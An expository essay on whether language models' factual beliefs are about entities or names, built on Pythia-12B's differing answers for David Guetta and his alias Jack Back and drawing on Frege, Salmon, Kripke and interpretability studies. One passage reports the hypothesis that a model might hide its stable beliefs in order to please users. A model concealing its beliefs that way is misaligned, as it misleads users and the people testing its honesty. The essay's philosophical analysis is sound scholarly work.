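# Do language models believe facts about things or about names?

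## The problem and the concepts it needs

Most people, places and works go by more than one name. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, can answer a question about a person correctly under one name and wrongly under another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example using David Guetta and his pseudonym, Jack Back. Pythia-12B, a model with about twelve billion adjustable parameters, answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation and "actor" when asked for Jack Back's.

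Pythia-12B gives Guetta's occupation correctly under his better-known name but wrongly under the name Jack Back, so it is unclear what the model believes, and about whom. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since one man could work as a DJ and also act. It would be natural to say that the model knows what Guetta does for a living, and about as natural to say that it has no idea what Jack Back does. But both cannot be quite right if knowing something about Guetta is the same as knowing it about Jack Back. This matters in practice because a test of a model's honesty compares its answers with its beliefs, which a tester cannot do without being able to say what the model believes.

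Software splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and a language model receives them in order. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. After training, the weights stay the same from one question to the next. For each question, the model uses the weights and the question's tokens to compute a new set of numbers called activations. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" are names for the same man, but they have no word in common, so the model starts from quite different tokens for each. Any connection between the names must come from the weights, and it can have entered them only through the training text, either because a document states that the names belong to one man or because the names appear in similar contexts.

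An entity is the person, place or thing that a name stands for. Its canonical name is the one under which a reference work or dataset lists it (for Guetta, the title of his Wikipedia article), and any other name or spelling is an alias. Two names co-refer when they stand for the same entity. Factual recall means answering from the model's weights, with no document to consult. Recall is name-dependent when it succeeds under one name of an entity and fails under another. Nishida and colleagues observed this in every class of model they tested.

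### Frege's puzzle

Philosophers have argued about a human version of this problem since 1892, when the German logician Gottlob Frege raised it. The usual illustration treats the Superman stories as fact. Lois Lane, a reporter, admires Superman and works beside Clark Kent, and she does not realise that they are the same man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* presents the trouble as a short inference:

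1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois believes that Superman can fly.
3. So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The first two lines are true in the story, and the third looks false. Yet the third comes from replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing, which usually keeps a sentence true. If Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, then Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. The replacement can fail when a sentence is about a name. "Istanbul" has eight letters, but "Constantinople" has fourteen. Belief reports are puzzling because they fit neither pattern well. Lois's belief is about a man, not a word, but whether the report is true still seems to depend on which name it uses.

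Lois's ignorance that Superman is Clark Kent explains why she never draws the conclusion herself. It cannot explain how a sound rule leads from two truths to a falsehood, because the argument does not include her awareness of the identity as a premise. The same rule would even prove that she does know the identity. She surely realises that Superman is Superman, so replacing the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent" yields the conclusion that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

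The verdict that line 3 is false rests on assumptions about how a person's words show her beliefs. These assumptions also matter for a language model, because its words are most of a tester's evidence. One of them, which Saul Kripke named disquotation in 1979, is that someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. The converse is that someone who denies a sentence in the same way, or withholds acceptance from it, does not believe what it expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* derives the puzzle from this pair. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and denies "Clark Kent is strong". If the two sentences express the same thing, she both believes it and does not believe it, which is impossible. So either the sentences express different things or one of the assumptions is false.

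The converse assumption must be applied to Pythia-12B with care. When asked an open question, the model gave Jack Back a different occupation, but it did not deny that he is a DJ. It is also disputed whether a model can sincerely and reflectively accept or deny anything.

On Frege's account, the two sentences about Superman express different things. Frege distinguished a name's reference, the entity it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that entity (also called a mode of presentation). "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same reference but different senses, so Lois can rationally accept one sentence and reject the other. Frege added that in a report of someone's belief, a name stands for its usual sense instead of its usual reference. Swapping the names in line 2 therefore changes what the report is about, and the inference fails.

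The main rival answer descends from Bertrand Russell and relies on singular propositions. A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a believer believes. A singular proposition has the entity itself as a part, so the proposition that Superman is strong consists of the man himself, rather than a description of him, and the property of being strong. *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which Sally reasons, on purely general grounds, that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person happens to be Bill. He makes Sally's belief true, but she believes no singular proposition about him, because her reasoning wasn't about him in particular. Brenda, who has watched a delighted Bill from her hotel room, plausibly does believe one.

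"Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" combine the same man with the same property, so on this account they express a single proposition. Some philosophers accept the consequence that Lois believes Clark Kent is strong, although she would never put it that way.

Ordinary language has room for both ways of speaking. Here are two reports of one belief, which Lois might have formed while watching a man in a cape rise over the city:

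- Lois believes that Superman can fly.
- Superman is someone who Lois believes can fly.

In its usual reading, the first report is de dicto, meaning that it says both what Lois believes and how she thinks of the man. The second is de re, meaning that it says which man her belief is about but not how she thinks of him. In a de re report, the speaker can use whichever name the audience will recognise. If Superman is someone who Lois believes can fly, then so is Clark Kent, even though she would deny that Clark can fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction in three ways: by the grammar of the report, by whether the report stays true when one co-referring name replaces another, and by whether the report directly attributes a property to the entity. The replacement test bears most closely on names.

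Likewise, one can say that Pythia-12B believes that David Guetta is a DJ, or that David Guetta is someone who Pythia-12B believes is a DJ. If the second report, the de re one, is true, then Jack Back is also someone who Pythia-12B believes is a DJ, even though the model answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back. If that answer also expressed a belief, then Guetta is someone who the model believes is an actor. Both reports are coherent, but someone who had only the de re reports could not predict which answer the model would give to which question.

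### Where a belief would sit in a network

A further distinction is between standing beliefs and judgments. A standing belief is inactive but ready for use, as when a person who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A judgment happens at a particular moment, as when somebody looks at the medal table and concludes that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where the weights would encode standing beliefs and the activations would encode present judgments.

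On this picture, "DJ" and "actor" each express at most a judgment. The model gave the two answers in separate runs with the same weights. So if Pythia-12B has a standing belief about Guetta's occupation, it still had that belief when it answered "actor", and the wrong answer does not show that the belief is missing. The right answer shows only that the weights can produce a correct judgment from the tokens of one name, and a standing belief about a man might require more than that. When a model's verdict depends on the prompt, Chalmers takes this, on the face of it, as a case of different judgments at different times.

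Some philosophers would object to this whole discussion because they think language models have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers cites Murray Shanahan's 2022 argument against describing current models as having beliefs or knowledge. Chalmers avoids the objection by speaking of generalized attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal without thinking. Belief in this thin sense is enough to raise the question about names, because a representation inside the model might represent a man or a string of letters. Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

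### Three explanations of a miss

Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the question uses the canonical name, but incorrectly when it uses an alias. At least three things may have happened inside the model, and each would imply something different about what the model believes.

The model may lack the information it needs. In the Guetta case, its weights evidently hold something that leads from "David Guetta" to "DJ", but they may hold nothing that connects "Jack Back" to that man or that line of work. The model would then be guessing. An example from Nishida and colleagues hints at this. Pythia-12B gives the right occupation for the baseball player Stan Coveleski, but it answers "actor" for the common misspelling "Stan Covaleski", as it does for "Jack Back". Perhaps this model tends to answer "actor" for any personal name it cannot connect with anything. Two examples are far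 too few to establish that, but they are a reason to hesitate before treating a wrong answer as the expression of a false belief.

The model may also have stored a usable link between the two names, perhaps from a document that lists Guetta's pseudonyms, but not use it when asked about Jack Back's occupation. People have similar lapses when they cannot recall what an acquaintance does for a living and then remember it a minute later. If this explanation is right, a better question should help, such as one that first asks who Jack Back is or mentions dance music.

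The model may instead hold the information under another mode of presentation. It would have, in effect, one record for Guetta and one for Jack Back, and would not treat them as records of the same man. Retrieval would be working properly, since each name would lead to its own record. Lois is in this situation. She lacks a piece of information, so a hint that merely jogged her memory would not help. A model in her situation should start answering correctly once someone tells it that Jack Back is Guetta.

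This last case differs only slightly from plain absence, because in both the weights don't encode that the two names refer to the same person. They differ in whether "Jack Back" is, for the model, a way of thinking of anybody. Lois has talked to Clark Kent and holds many opinions about him, but a model may hold none about Jack Back if the name appeared only a few times in its training data. A single wrong answer fits all three explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires asking further questions or examining the model's internals.

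In a Frege case, a thinker accepts a claim under one name and not under another because it does not know or accept that the names co-refer. Lois is an example, since she would conclude at once that Clark Kent can fly if she learned who he is. A model's miss may have a different cause. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether Jack Back is David Guetta and still, in a separate run, answer "actor" when asked for Jack Back's occupation, because the computation behind the second answer may not use the identity. Such behaviour would be strange in a person with a normal memory, but it is less strange in a network that computes each answer afresh.

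Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names referred to the same entity. With matching and non-matching pairs weighted equally, the model was right 52.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If its yes-or-no answers are a fair measure of what it has learned, the model may often not know that two names refer to the same entity. But it linked initialisms and long names to their canonical names about equally well, while its factual recall held up better with long names than with initialisms. Something besides ignorance of the identity must therefore contribute to its failures to recall facts.

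Philosophers and researchers can describe the Guetta case in four main ways. The first is that the model's belief is about Guetta himself, so it believes Jack Back to be a DJ even while it answers "actor". The second is that the model has beliefs about entities only under a mode of presentation, so it may believe something of the man as David Guetta that it does not believe of him as Jack Back. The third, more sceptical view is that the weights store associations between words, and neither answer expresses a belief about any man. The fourth is that belief comes in degrees, and a model believes Guetta to be a DJ to the extent that its answers and internal states support this across different names, questions and uses.

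## The view that the model believes facts about the entity itself

If someone who speaks only French says "Londres est jolie", we would say she believes that London is pretty, even if she had never come across the word "London". This ordinary practice is the best support for the view that Pythia-12B, which answered "DJ" for David Guetta, also believes that Jack Back is a DJ. A belief report uses the reporter's words to say what the world would be like if the belief were true, so the believer doesn't have to use the same words.

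Requiring success under every name would be too strict. If Guetta adopted another pseudonym tomorrow, his oldest friends would fail a question that used it, but they would not have lost any belief about what he does. If no one name has a special standing either, then success under a single name seems to be enough. This argument isn't conclusive, because one could require success under most names, or under the names that matter in a given conversation, but anyone who requires more than one name has to explain how many and why.

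In *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson supports the same conclusion with "furze" and "gorse", two English words for the same shrub. Penny learned "furze" from bushes in yellow flower and "gorse" elsewhere, from bushes with dull brown needles and no flowers. She accepts "Furze has yellow flowers" but not "Gorse has yellow flowers". The reports "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" should still be true or false together, because they differ only in a pair of synonyms, and what a sentence means depends on what its words mean and how they fit together.

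A follower of Frege might reply that "furze" and "gorse" have different senses for Penny. Williamson answers that the words in a belief report mean what the reporter means by them, and for the reporter they are synonyms. Names are a less clear case, because Frege's followers deny that two names for one man must have the same meaning. Still, the example shows that the puzzle can arise without any difference in meaning.

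### Belief under at least one guise

Nathan Salmon developed the view in his book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986), and *Illogical Belief* (Salmon 1989) restates it. Like other philosophers who follow Russell, he holds that "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" express the same singular proposition, because both names refer to the same man. On his view, to believe of this man that he is a DJ is to believe that proposition.

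A believer always takes a proposition in some way or other, and Salmon calls such a way a guise. He then explains belief, which seems to relate a believer to a proposition, through a relation among three things that he writes as BEL. BEL(A, p, g) holds when A mentally assents to the proposition p while taking it under the guise g. Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn’t He?*, gives the definitions in symbols, where "∃g" means "there is at least one guise g such that":

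- A believes p: ∃g [A grasps p by means of g, and BEL(A, p, g)]
- A withholds belief from p: ∃g [A grasps p by means of g, and not BEL(A, p, g)]

Someone can both believe a proposition and withhold belief from it, because she can assent to it under one guise and not under another. Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly, since she assents to that proposition when someone puts it to her as "Superman can fly". She also withholds belief from it, since she does not assent when it is put as "Clark Kent can fly". Failing to believe it is a stronger condition, which requires that she assent under no guise.

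Suppose a model has read club listings that mention David Guetta only by his alias Jack Back. It reliably answers "DJ" when asked about Jack Back, but fails under "David Guetta" and every other name. On Salmon's analysis, this model believes that David Guetta is a DJ just as truly as a model that succeeds under all his names. The canonical name has no special status, since it is only the guise that reference works happen to use. The model also withholds the same belief under the names where it fails. Because assent happens at a particular moment, applying the analysis to a model requires treating a standing belief as a disposition to assent when a question presents the proposition under the right guise.

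Surprisingly, Salmon's analysis implies that Lois believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she accepts "Superman is Superman". It likewise implies that a model that accepts "David Guetta is David Guetta" believes that Jack Back is David Guetta. Nishida and colleagues found Pythia-12B close to chance at judging whether two names co-refer. On this view, the model lacked a belief about the names rather than about the person they name.

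These verdicts sound false, and Salmon has to explain why. He thinks that people use a report such as "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" to also convey that she would accept the sentence "Clark Kent can fly", which is false even though the report is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to saying "John is sober today" about a man who never drinks, which is true but misleading. Williamson doubts that this is the whole explanation, because people flatly deny that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly, and the risk of misleading someone would only justify their keeping quiet about a truth. He traces the mistake to the rule of thumb that you can find out what people believe by asking them whether they agree. The rule usually works, but its result can change with the wording of the question even when the proposition stays the same. A tester who asks a model about Jack Back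 is relying on this rule.

### Prediction, contradiction and luck

On this analysis, belief may seem to require too little to be useful. Someone who knows only that a model believes Guetta to be a DJ cannot predict its answer about Jack Back. Salmon can reply that its answers can be predicted from guises. The model assents under "David Guetta" but not under "Jack Back", and someone who knows both facts can predict both answers.

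A critic may then ask why we still need to attribute the belief itself. One of Williamson's examples suggests an answer. A person looks at a tree to find out whether it is dead. Her evidence is visual and her hypothesis is in words, so the only connection between them is through how the world must be for each to be accurate. Similarly, a tester needs beliefs about entities to say that a model's answers in French and English concern the same city, or that they are true of it. This is a good reply, but it concedes that the belief gives only the conditions under which the model is right. Anyone who wants to predict what the model will say next must still look at the guises.

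The view also makes it easy for a model to have contradictory beliefs. "DJ" and "actor" are compatible, but a model might give one birth year for David Guetta and another for Jack Back. If both answers express beliefs, the model believes incompatible things about the same man. Salmón accepts this result for Pierre, a character invented by Kripke. Pierre grows up speaking French, later learns English by living among its speakers, and never realises that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. He accepts both "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty". On Salmón's account, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, but he is not irrational, because he holds the two beliefs under different guises. If Pierre instead said that he had no opinion about "London", he would be suspending judgment on something he also believes. A model that answers "DJ" for Guetta and "I don't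 know" for Jack Back would be in the same position.

This defence works well for Pierre, who could not discover the conflict by thinking harder, but less well for a model that gives two birth years under the same name when a tester rewords the question. If each rewording brings a new guise, no inconsistency could count against the model, and guises would explain nothing. It is better to tie guises to names and accept that a model can be inconsistent under a single guise. Salmon allows this, since he requires different guises for conflicting attitudes only when the believer is fully rational.

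On Salmon's view, a believer needs only one guise but must assent under that guise, and a single correct answer may not show assent. Suppose that "actor" is Pythia-12B's default answer for unfamiliar names. If a tester asks about the pseudonym of someone who really is an actor, the model will be right by accident. Because it would have given the same answer for any unfamiliar name, its answer is poor evidence that it assents to anything about this person. A tester can look for assent by rewording the question and offering false alternatives, always with the same name.

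Lucky guesses are still a statistical problem when a tester tries many names. If each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, independent trials with ten names have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct guess. A tester who tries many names must therefore require much stronger evidence that a single success wasn't luck than one who tries only one name.

### Whether the model's names refer

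On Salmon's analysis, believing something about Guetta requires grasping a proposition that contains Guetta himself. Pythia-12B's only input is text, so it has had no direct contact with him or his music. One might conclude that the names it uses refer to nobody, and that it cannot have a belief about him under any guise.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, resist this conclusion by appealing to externalism, the theory that a word's reference depends on the history of its use and not on what the speaker knows. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends the same words in a text message. Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from a one-sentence article that makes this claim, which is false because it was Gödel who proved it. Luke has still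 said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

Luke's one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel, not Peano, so it cannot be what connects his word "Peano" to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the connection comes from his place in a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", partly by relying on people who can. A model trained on the sentence Luke read gets the name from the same history. People used the words in its training text to refer to things, even if the model has no other access to those things.

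Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Their argument depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, which might require an intention to use words as the community does. They reject any version of this condition that would exclude young children, who refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model could have the kind of implicit intention that a child has. They end by imagining Izzy, who has been isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. This suggests that isolation does not prevent reference, but Izzy has a human mind and presumably has the intentions that a model may lack.

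If the argument succeeds, it gives the entity view important support. The name "Jack Back" has a history that leads to Guetta, just as the misspelling "Stan Covaleski" has one that leads to the baseball player Stan Coveleski. A model could therefore use "Jack Back" to refer to Guetta even if it had nothing true to say about him, as Luke does with Peano. If the model then asserted that Jack Back is an actor, its claim would be about Guetta rather than an imaginary person.

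Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers. Even if the words do refer, that does not show that the model has beliefs, because the words in a printed encyclopedia also refer and an encyclopedia has no beliefs.

### Whether the model represents the entity

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for what is missing in a model's activations instead of its text. They examine five conditions that philosophers have proposed for a state to represent something:

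- It carries information about the world.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
- It takes part in recognisable patterns of reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- A process of selection, such as evolution or training, gave it its function.

They argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Since the model might have carried this information without using it, the researchers also edited the activations to change the encoded state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit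 the altered board.

Work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark bears more directly on the problem of names. They found that Llama-2 models' activations at the end of a place name encode the place's location accurately enough for a simple probe to reproduce much of the world map.

Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the worry that no cat has ever affected a language model. Cats caused people to write about them, and that writing shaped the model's activations, so cats do affect the model indirectly. In any case, they argue, a representation need not be caused by what it represents. A barometer represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

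None of this shows that a model has one representation for each entity. A probe that finds the right location after "Istanbul" leaves "Constantinople" untested. That is compatible with the entity view, which requires success under only one guise, but the representation under that guise must be about the city itself. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that structure alone may not determine what a representation is about, since different sets of things can share a structure. If so, something else, such as causal history, must fix the referent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a representation's function depends on the later parts of the system that use it as well as on its origin. This complicates the case of aliases. An activation that follows "Jack Back" may be about Guetta because of its history. But if the later layers use it only to produce a default answer for unknown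 people, it may not be about him under a theory that counts use.

Belief requires more than representation, because beliefs also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability, where a small change to the prompt alters what a model does, as potentially the most serious threat to crediting models with beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have stable beliefs that its words do not reveal, perhaps because it aims to please the user. Neither reply explains the Guetta case well. If each question produced a separate agent, Pythia-12B would have no belief that holds across both, and there is no evident reason why it would conceal Guetta's occupation under only one of his names. Guises offer a better explanation where they apply. If the answers change with the name but not with other changes of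 wording, the instability is what Salmon's analysis predicts. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs.

### The cost to a theory of knowledge

Williamson thinks the entity view is probably true of belief reports, and he applies it to knowledge. Everyone knows without looking at the sky that Hesperus is Hesperus. On this view, they thereby also know without looking that Hesperus is Phosphorus, although astronomers had to establish that both names refer to Venus.

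On this view, people can also be confused about their own evidence. Penny has seen furze in flower, so her evidence includes the fact that furze has yellow flowers. If asked whether it includes the fact that gorse has yellow flowers, she will say "no" or "I don't know". These are the same fact, so she both knows and doubts a single truth about her own evidence. Since what it is rational to believe depends on one's evidence, even a careful thinker may be unable to tell what it is rational for her to believe. Williamson considers saying that people at least know their own guises, or the mental files behind them, but he thinks they can be confused about those too.

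The mere possibility that two names refer to the same thing can cause a similar problem. In an example from Williamson, Dominic knows that K2 is 8,611 metres high and wrongly suspects that K2 and Kangchenjunga are the same mountain. His evidence does not include the claim that Kangchenjunga is 8,611 metres high, but he cannot know that his evidence lacks this claim, because for all he knows they are the same mountain. A model may be in the same position when a user asks whether it knows what some unfamiliar person does for a living. To know that the right answer is "no", it would have to rule out that the person is someone it knows under another name.

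The view has the most trouble with probabilities. The rule that one guise is enough works for belief, which a thinker either has or lacks, but a thinker's probability for a proposition must be a single number. Suppose a model gives one birth year a probability of 0.8 after the name "David Guetta" and a different year a probability of 0.7 after "Jack Back". Under the rule, each year would then have two conflicting probabilities. Taking the higher figure for each year does not help, because the two would add up to 1.5 even though both years cannot be right.

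Williamson concludes that probabilities for facts about entities must be connected only very indirectly with what a thinker says, not that such probabilities make no sense. To show how things look to a confused thinker, he suggests a modelling device that treats two names for the same thing as if they could stand for different things, even though this is impossible. For Pythia-12B, the device would allow "Jack Back is a DJ" and "David Guetta is a DJ" to have different probabilities. This would describe the model's answers more closely, but the calculation would have to ignore the fact that both sentences are about the same man.

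## The view that its beliefs depend on how the entity is presented

A follower of Frege can give "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" different probabilities without adding anything to the theory. Frege holds that the two sentences express different thoughts, where a thought is the sense of a whole sentence. By his criterion, two thoughts differ if a rational person who understands both sentences can accept one while doubting the other. Someone who owns Guetta's records and has seen the name Jack Back only on a poster could do this without any mistake in reasoning. The thoughts therefore differ, and believing one does not amount to believing the other.

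On this view, Pythia-12B may believe that David Guetta is a DJ without believing that Jack Back, Guetta's alias, is one. The view treats senses as part of what someone believes, unlike Salmon's guises, which affect only how a believer takes a proposition. So people who deny that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly are right, and nobody has to explain their denial away. The view also suits people who test models, because the beliefs it attributes to a model change when the model's answers change.

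The criterion doesn't apply to every pair of names. Unnsteinsson (2019), in *Frege's puzzle is about identity after all*, argues that co-referring names can strike a thinker differently only if she lacks the true belief that they co-refer. Most people know that JFK is John F. Kennedy, so they learn nothing more from "JFK was Catholic" than from "John F. Kennedy was Catholic". A thinker may lack this belief because she has no opinion or because she thinks the names belong to two people. She may also not know one of the names, but Unnsteinsson agrees with Salmon that this case raises no puzzle, because she doesn't understand one of the sentences. If the name Jack Back was rare in Pythia-12B's training data, the model's answer "actor" isn't evidence about senses.

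Unnsteinsson's argument assumes that thinkers believe whatever follows from their beliefs. No language model or person is rational in that sense. A weaker standard, which a tester can check, would count a model as rational about Guetta if its answers under a single name stay consistent when the wording changes and it applies an identity stated in the prompt. If the prompt states that Jack Back is David Guetta and the model still answers that one is a DJ and the other isn't, it has reasoned badly, and its answers aren't evidence of two thoughts.

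Alternatively, the rational subject could be an ideal reasoner who has exactly the information in the model's weights and draws every conclusion that follows from it. This is closer to Frege's wording, which concerns what a rational subject could do, and it disregards the model's lapses. But it is hard to apply, because we have no list of the information in a model's weights that is independent of what the model does with that information.

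### What could play the part of a sense

Frege said more about what senses do than about what they are. He compared understanding a name to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference, the image inside the telescope is the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is a private impression. Several speakers can share a sense, just as several observers can share the image in the telescope.

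Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, finds some of these features in a model's latent space, where words are represented as points in many dimensions. A word can have a position there even if it stands for nothing real. The same word in the same context gets the same representation, and the representations of the words in a sentence determine the representation of the sentence. Schüle also expects models with similar training data to arrive at similar representations, which would make them shareable. He does not claim that this is exactly what Frege meant.

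Schüle is more doubtful about reference, because the representations in a text-only model relate directly only to one another. He compares this with indirect speech, where, according to Frege, a word stands for its usual sense. If the comparison is right, a model handles every sentence much as English speakers handle the words after "Lois believes that", and we should expect its answers to change when one name for a thing replaces another. Mandelkern and Linzen argue, by contrast, that a model's words refer to things through the words' history, and Schüle allows that there may be an indirect connection of that kind.

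A single point in latent space is too specific to be a sense, since the name "David Guetta" gets a different point in each new sentence. A sense would have to be something that many points share. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, reviews evidence for such shared features in the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer reads and adds to. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. There is also evidence that models label particular entities. When a model reads that Alice is in Paris and Bob is in Tokyo, it attaches matching vectors to each person and their city, and if researchers swap these vectors, the model places Alice in Tokyo.

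Paperno's own case study, with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt, tries to separate reference from sense by experiment. Models that process both images and text had to say whether one object was to the left or right of another. The researchers changed the scene and its description separately, by swapping either the objects' positions in the image or their roles in the question. They found one direction in the models' activations that followed an object's position and another that followed its role, and they could alter each separately. Shifting the position signal reversed the models' spatial judgments up to 75–94% of the time. Paperno reads position as a property of the referent and role as a component of the sense.

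This is good evidence that a model can keep facts about an object separate from the way a question describes it. It is weaker evidence about names, because being the object a question asks about differs from being presented as Jack Back. The study covers four spatial relations in three fairly small models, and none of its tests gives one object two names that a model might fail to connect. Paperno leaves open whether a model determines a referent before a sense, or both together.

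In *A Type Theory of Sense*, Poernomo (2026) takes a more formal approach and treats a sense as a way of completing what a text has already laid down. In his worked example, a model continues the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." Two of its continuations concern a financial bank and two a riverbank. A second model turns each continuation into a vector, and the distance between two vectors measures how much the continuations differ. The two financial continuations are 0.585 apart and the two river continuations 0.455, while pairs that mix the two senses are farther apart, at 0.652 to 0.720.

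Whether these are two senses depends on the threshold. If continuations count as connected when they are no more than 0.60 apart, there are two groups. At 0.40 all four are separate, and at 0.70 they form a single group. Poernomo accepts this and treats every verdict as relative to an instrument and its resolution. A finer resolution keeps the separations found at a coarser one but may break the connections. He describes the empirical side as a pilot, and the example concerns one word with two meanings, not two names for one thing. Still, it shows that a claim about how many senses a model has is incomplete without a standard for what counts as the same sense.

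### Mental files

Mental files are better suited than Frege's senses to explaining why one particular model fails with "Jack Back" when many of Guetta's fans would not. Senses belong to a language and its speakers, whereas each thinker has its own files. A file collects information that the thinker treats as being about one object. Lois has one file for Superman and another for Clark Kent.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt the philosopher François Recanati's theory of files. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses borrowers. It receives a lot of data about a woman called Lucie and rates her as high risk. Cappelen and Dever suggest treating the data as a file. What the file is about depends on where its information came from, so it can be about Lucie even if everything in it is false of her. One could instead interpret the output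 as "whoever fits all this data is high risk", with the bank adding that Lucie is that person. But some of the data will probably be wrong, in which case Lucie does not fit all of it, and perhaps nobody does.

Information in a file can come from more than one person, so Cappelen and Dever borrow Gareth Evans's idea that a file is about the dominant source of its information. In Evans's story, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first their "Turnip" file is still about the youth, but as they see more of the stranger, he becomes its main source and the file comes to be about him. Cappelen and Dever think dominance depends partly on the interests of the people interpreting the system, and not simply on which source supplied the most facts. They favour whichever interpretation gives those people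 the most knowledge.

Suppose that Pythia-12B has a file that it uses when it reads "Jack Back". If most of the information in the file came from text about Guetta's side project, the file is about Guetta, even if it lists him as an actor. If most of it came from text about other men called Jack, the file may be about one of them or about nobody. The entry "actor" would look the same in each case, so we could not tell whom the file is about by examining its contents.

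The theory is harder to apply to a real language model than to SmartCredit, which receives one bundle of data per applicant. A language model's training adjusts the same weights on text about millions of people, and nothing in the weights marks where one file ends and the next begins. Cappelen and Dever admit that the framework is deeply metaphorical even when applied to people. They also agree with the philosopher Aiden Gray that calling a name the "label" on a file is only a placeholder for an account of how names and files connect.

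The file metaphor leads to testable claims about merging. When Lois learns that Clark Kent is Superman, she can combine her two files. A model that did the same would have to make the information it had under each name available under the other, including facts that no prompt had brought up. If the files gave different birth years, it would have to choose one or become less sure of both. Anything it later learned about Jack Back should also appear in its answers about David Guetta.

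A prompt stating that Jack Back is David Guetta can connect the two names in the model's activations for the length of a conversation. It doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with two separate files again. A right answer after such a prompt therefore shows that the model can use the identity, but not that it has merged the files. Merging them would require a change to the weights, and training the model to say "yes" when asked whether Jack Back is David Guetta might change nothing else. A better test would be to train the model on a new fact about Jack Back and then ask about David Guetta.

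### Pierre and Paderewski

Cases like Lois's seem to refute John Stuart Mill's theory that a name does nothing except refer to its bearer. In *A Puzzle about Belief*, Kripke (1979), whose own view of names is close to Mill's, replies that the same trouble arises when nobody replaces one name with another. His example is Pierre, who thinks badly of "London" because he lives in an ugly part of it. The argument, which the handout *Kripkes puzzle about belief* sets out in steps, runs as follows:

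1. Pierre sincerely accepts "Londres est jolie". By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. If a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another is true as well. So Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre sincerely accepts "London is not pretty". So he believes that London is not pretty.
4. Pierre does not accept "London is pretty". So, by the converse of disquotation, he does not believe that London is pretty.

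Steps 2 and 3 give Pierre contradictory beliefs, which is odd because he has reasoned well. Steps 2 and 4 are worse, because they make our own description of him contradictory. The argument uses only disquotation and translation, so a critic of Mill cannot blame the problem on swapping names. Kripke remarks that we can easily state all the relevant facts in one terminology, but that in another it seems impossible to describe the case consistently. We can say which sentences Pierre accepts and what he has seen, but we run into difficulty when we ask whether he believes that London is pretty.

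Frege's followers can answer that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre. But if those senses are descriptions, Kripke replies, in Philosophy News's summary, that Pierre might associate each name with the same description in its own language. If he learned the words of each description directly, without translating, he would have no way to tell that the descriptions match. Mental files handle this case better, because two files can be distinct even when their contents are the same.

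Kripke's other example involves only one language and one name. Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and later of Paderewski the statesman, and wrongly assumes they are different men. He now has two files under one name, and he may accept "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and reject it when thinking of the statesman. Similarly, a model might give different answers about the same name in a question about concerts and a question about governments. A tester who varies only the name would miss this, because the number of names doesn't show how many files there are.

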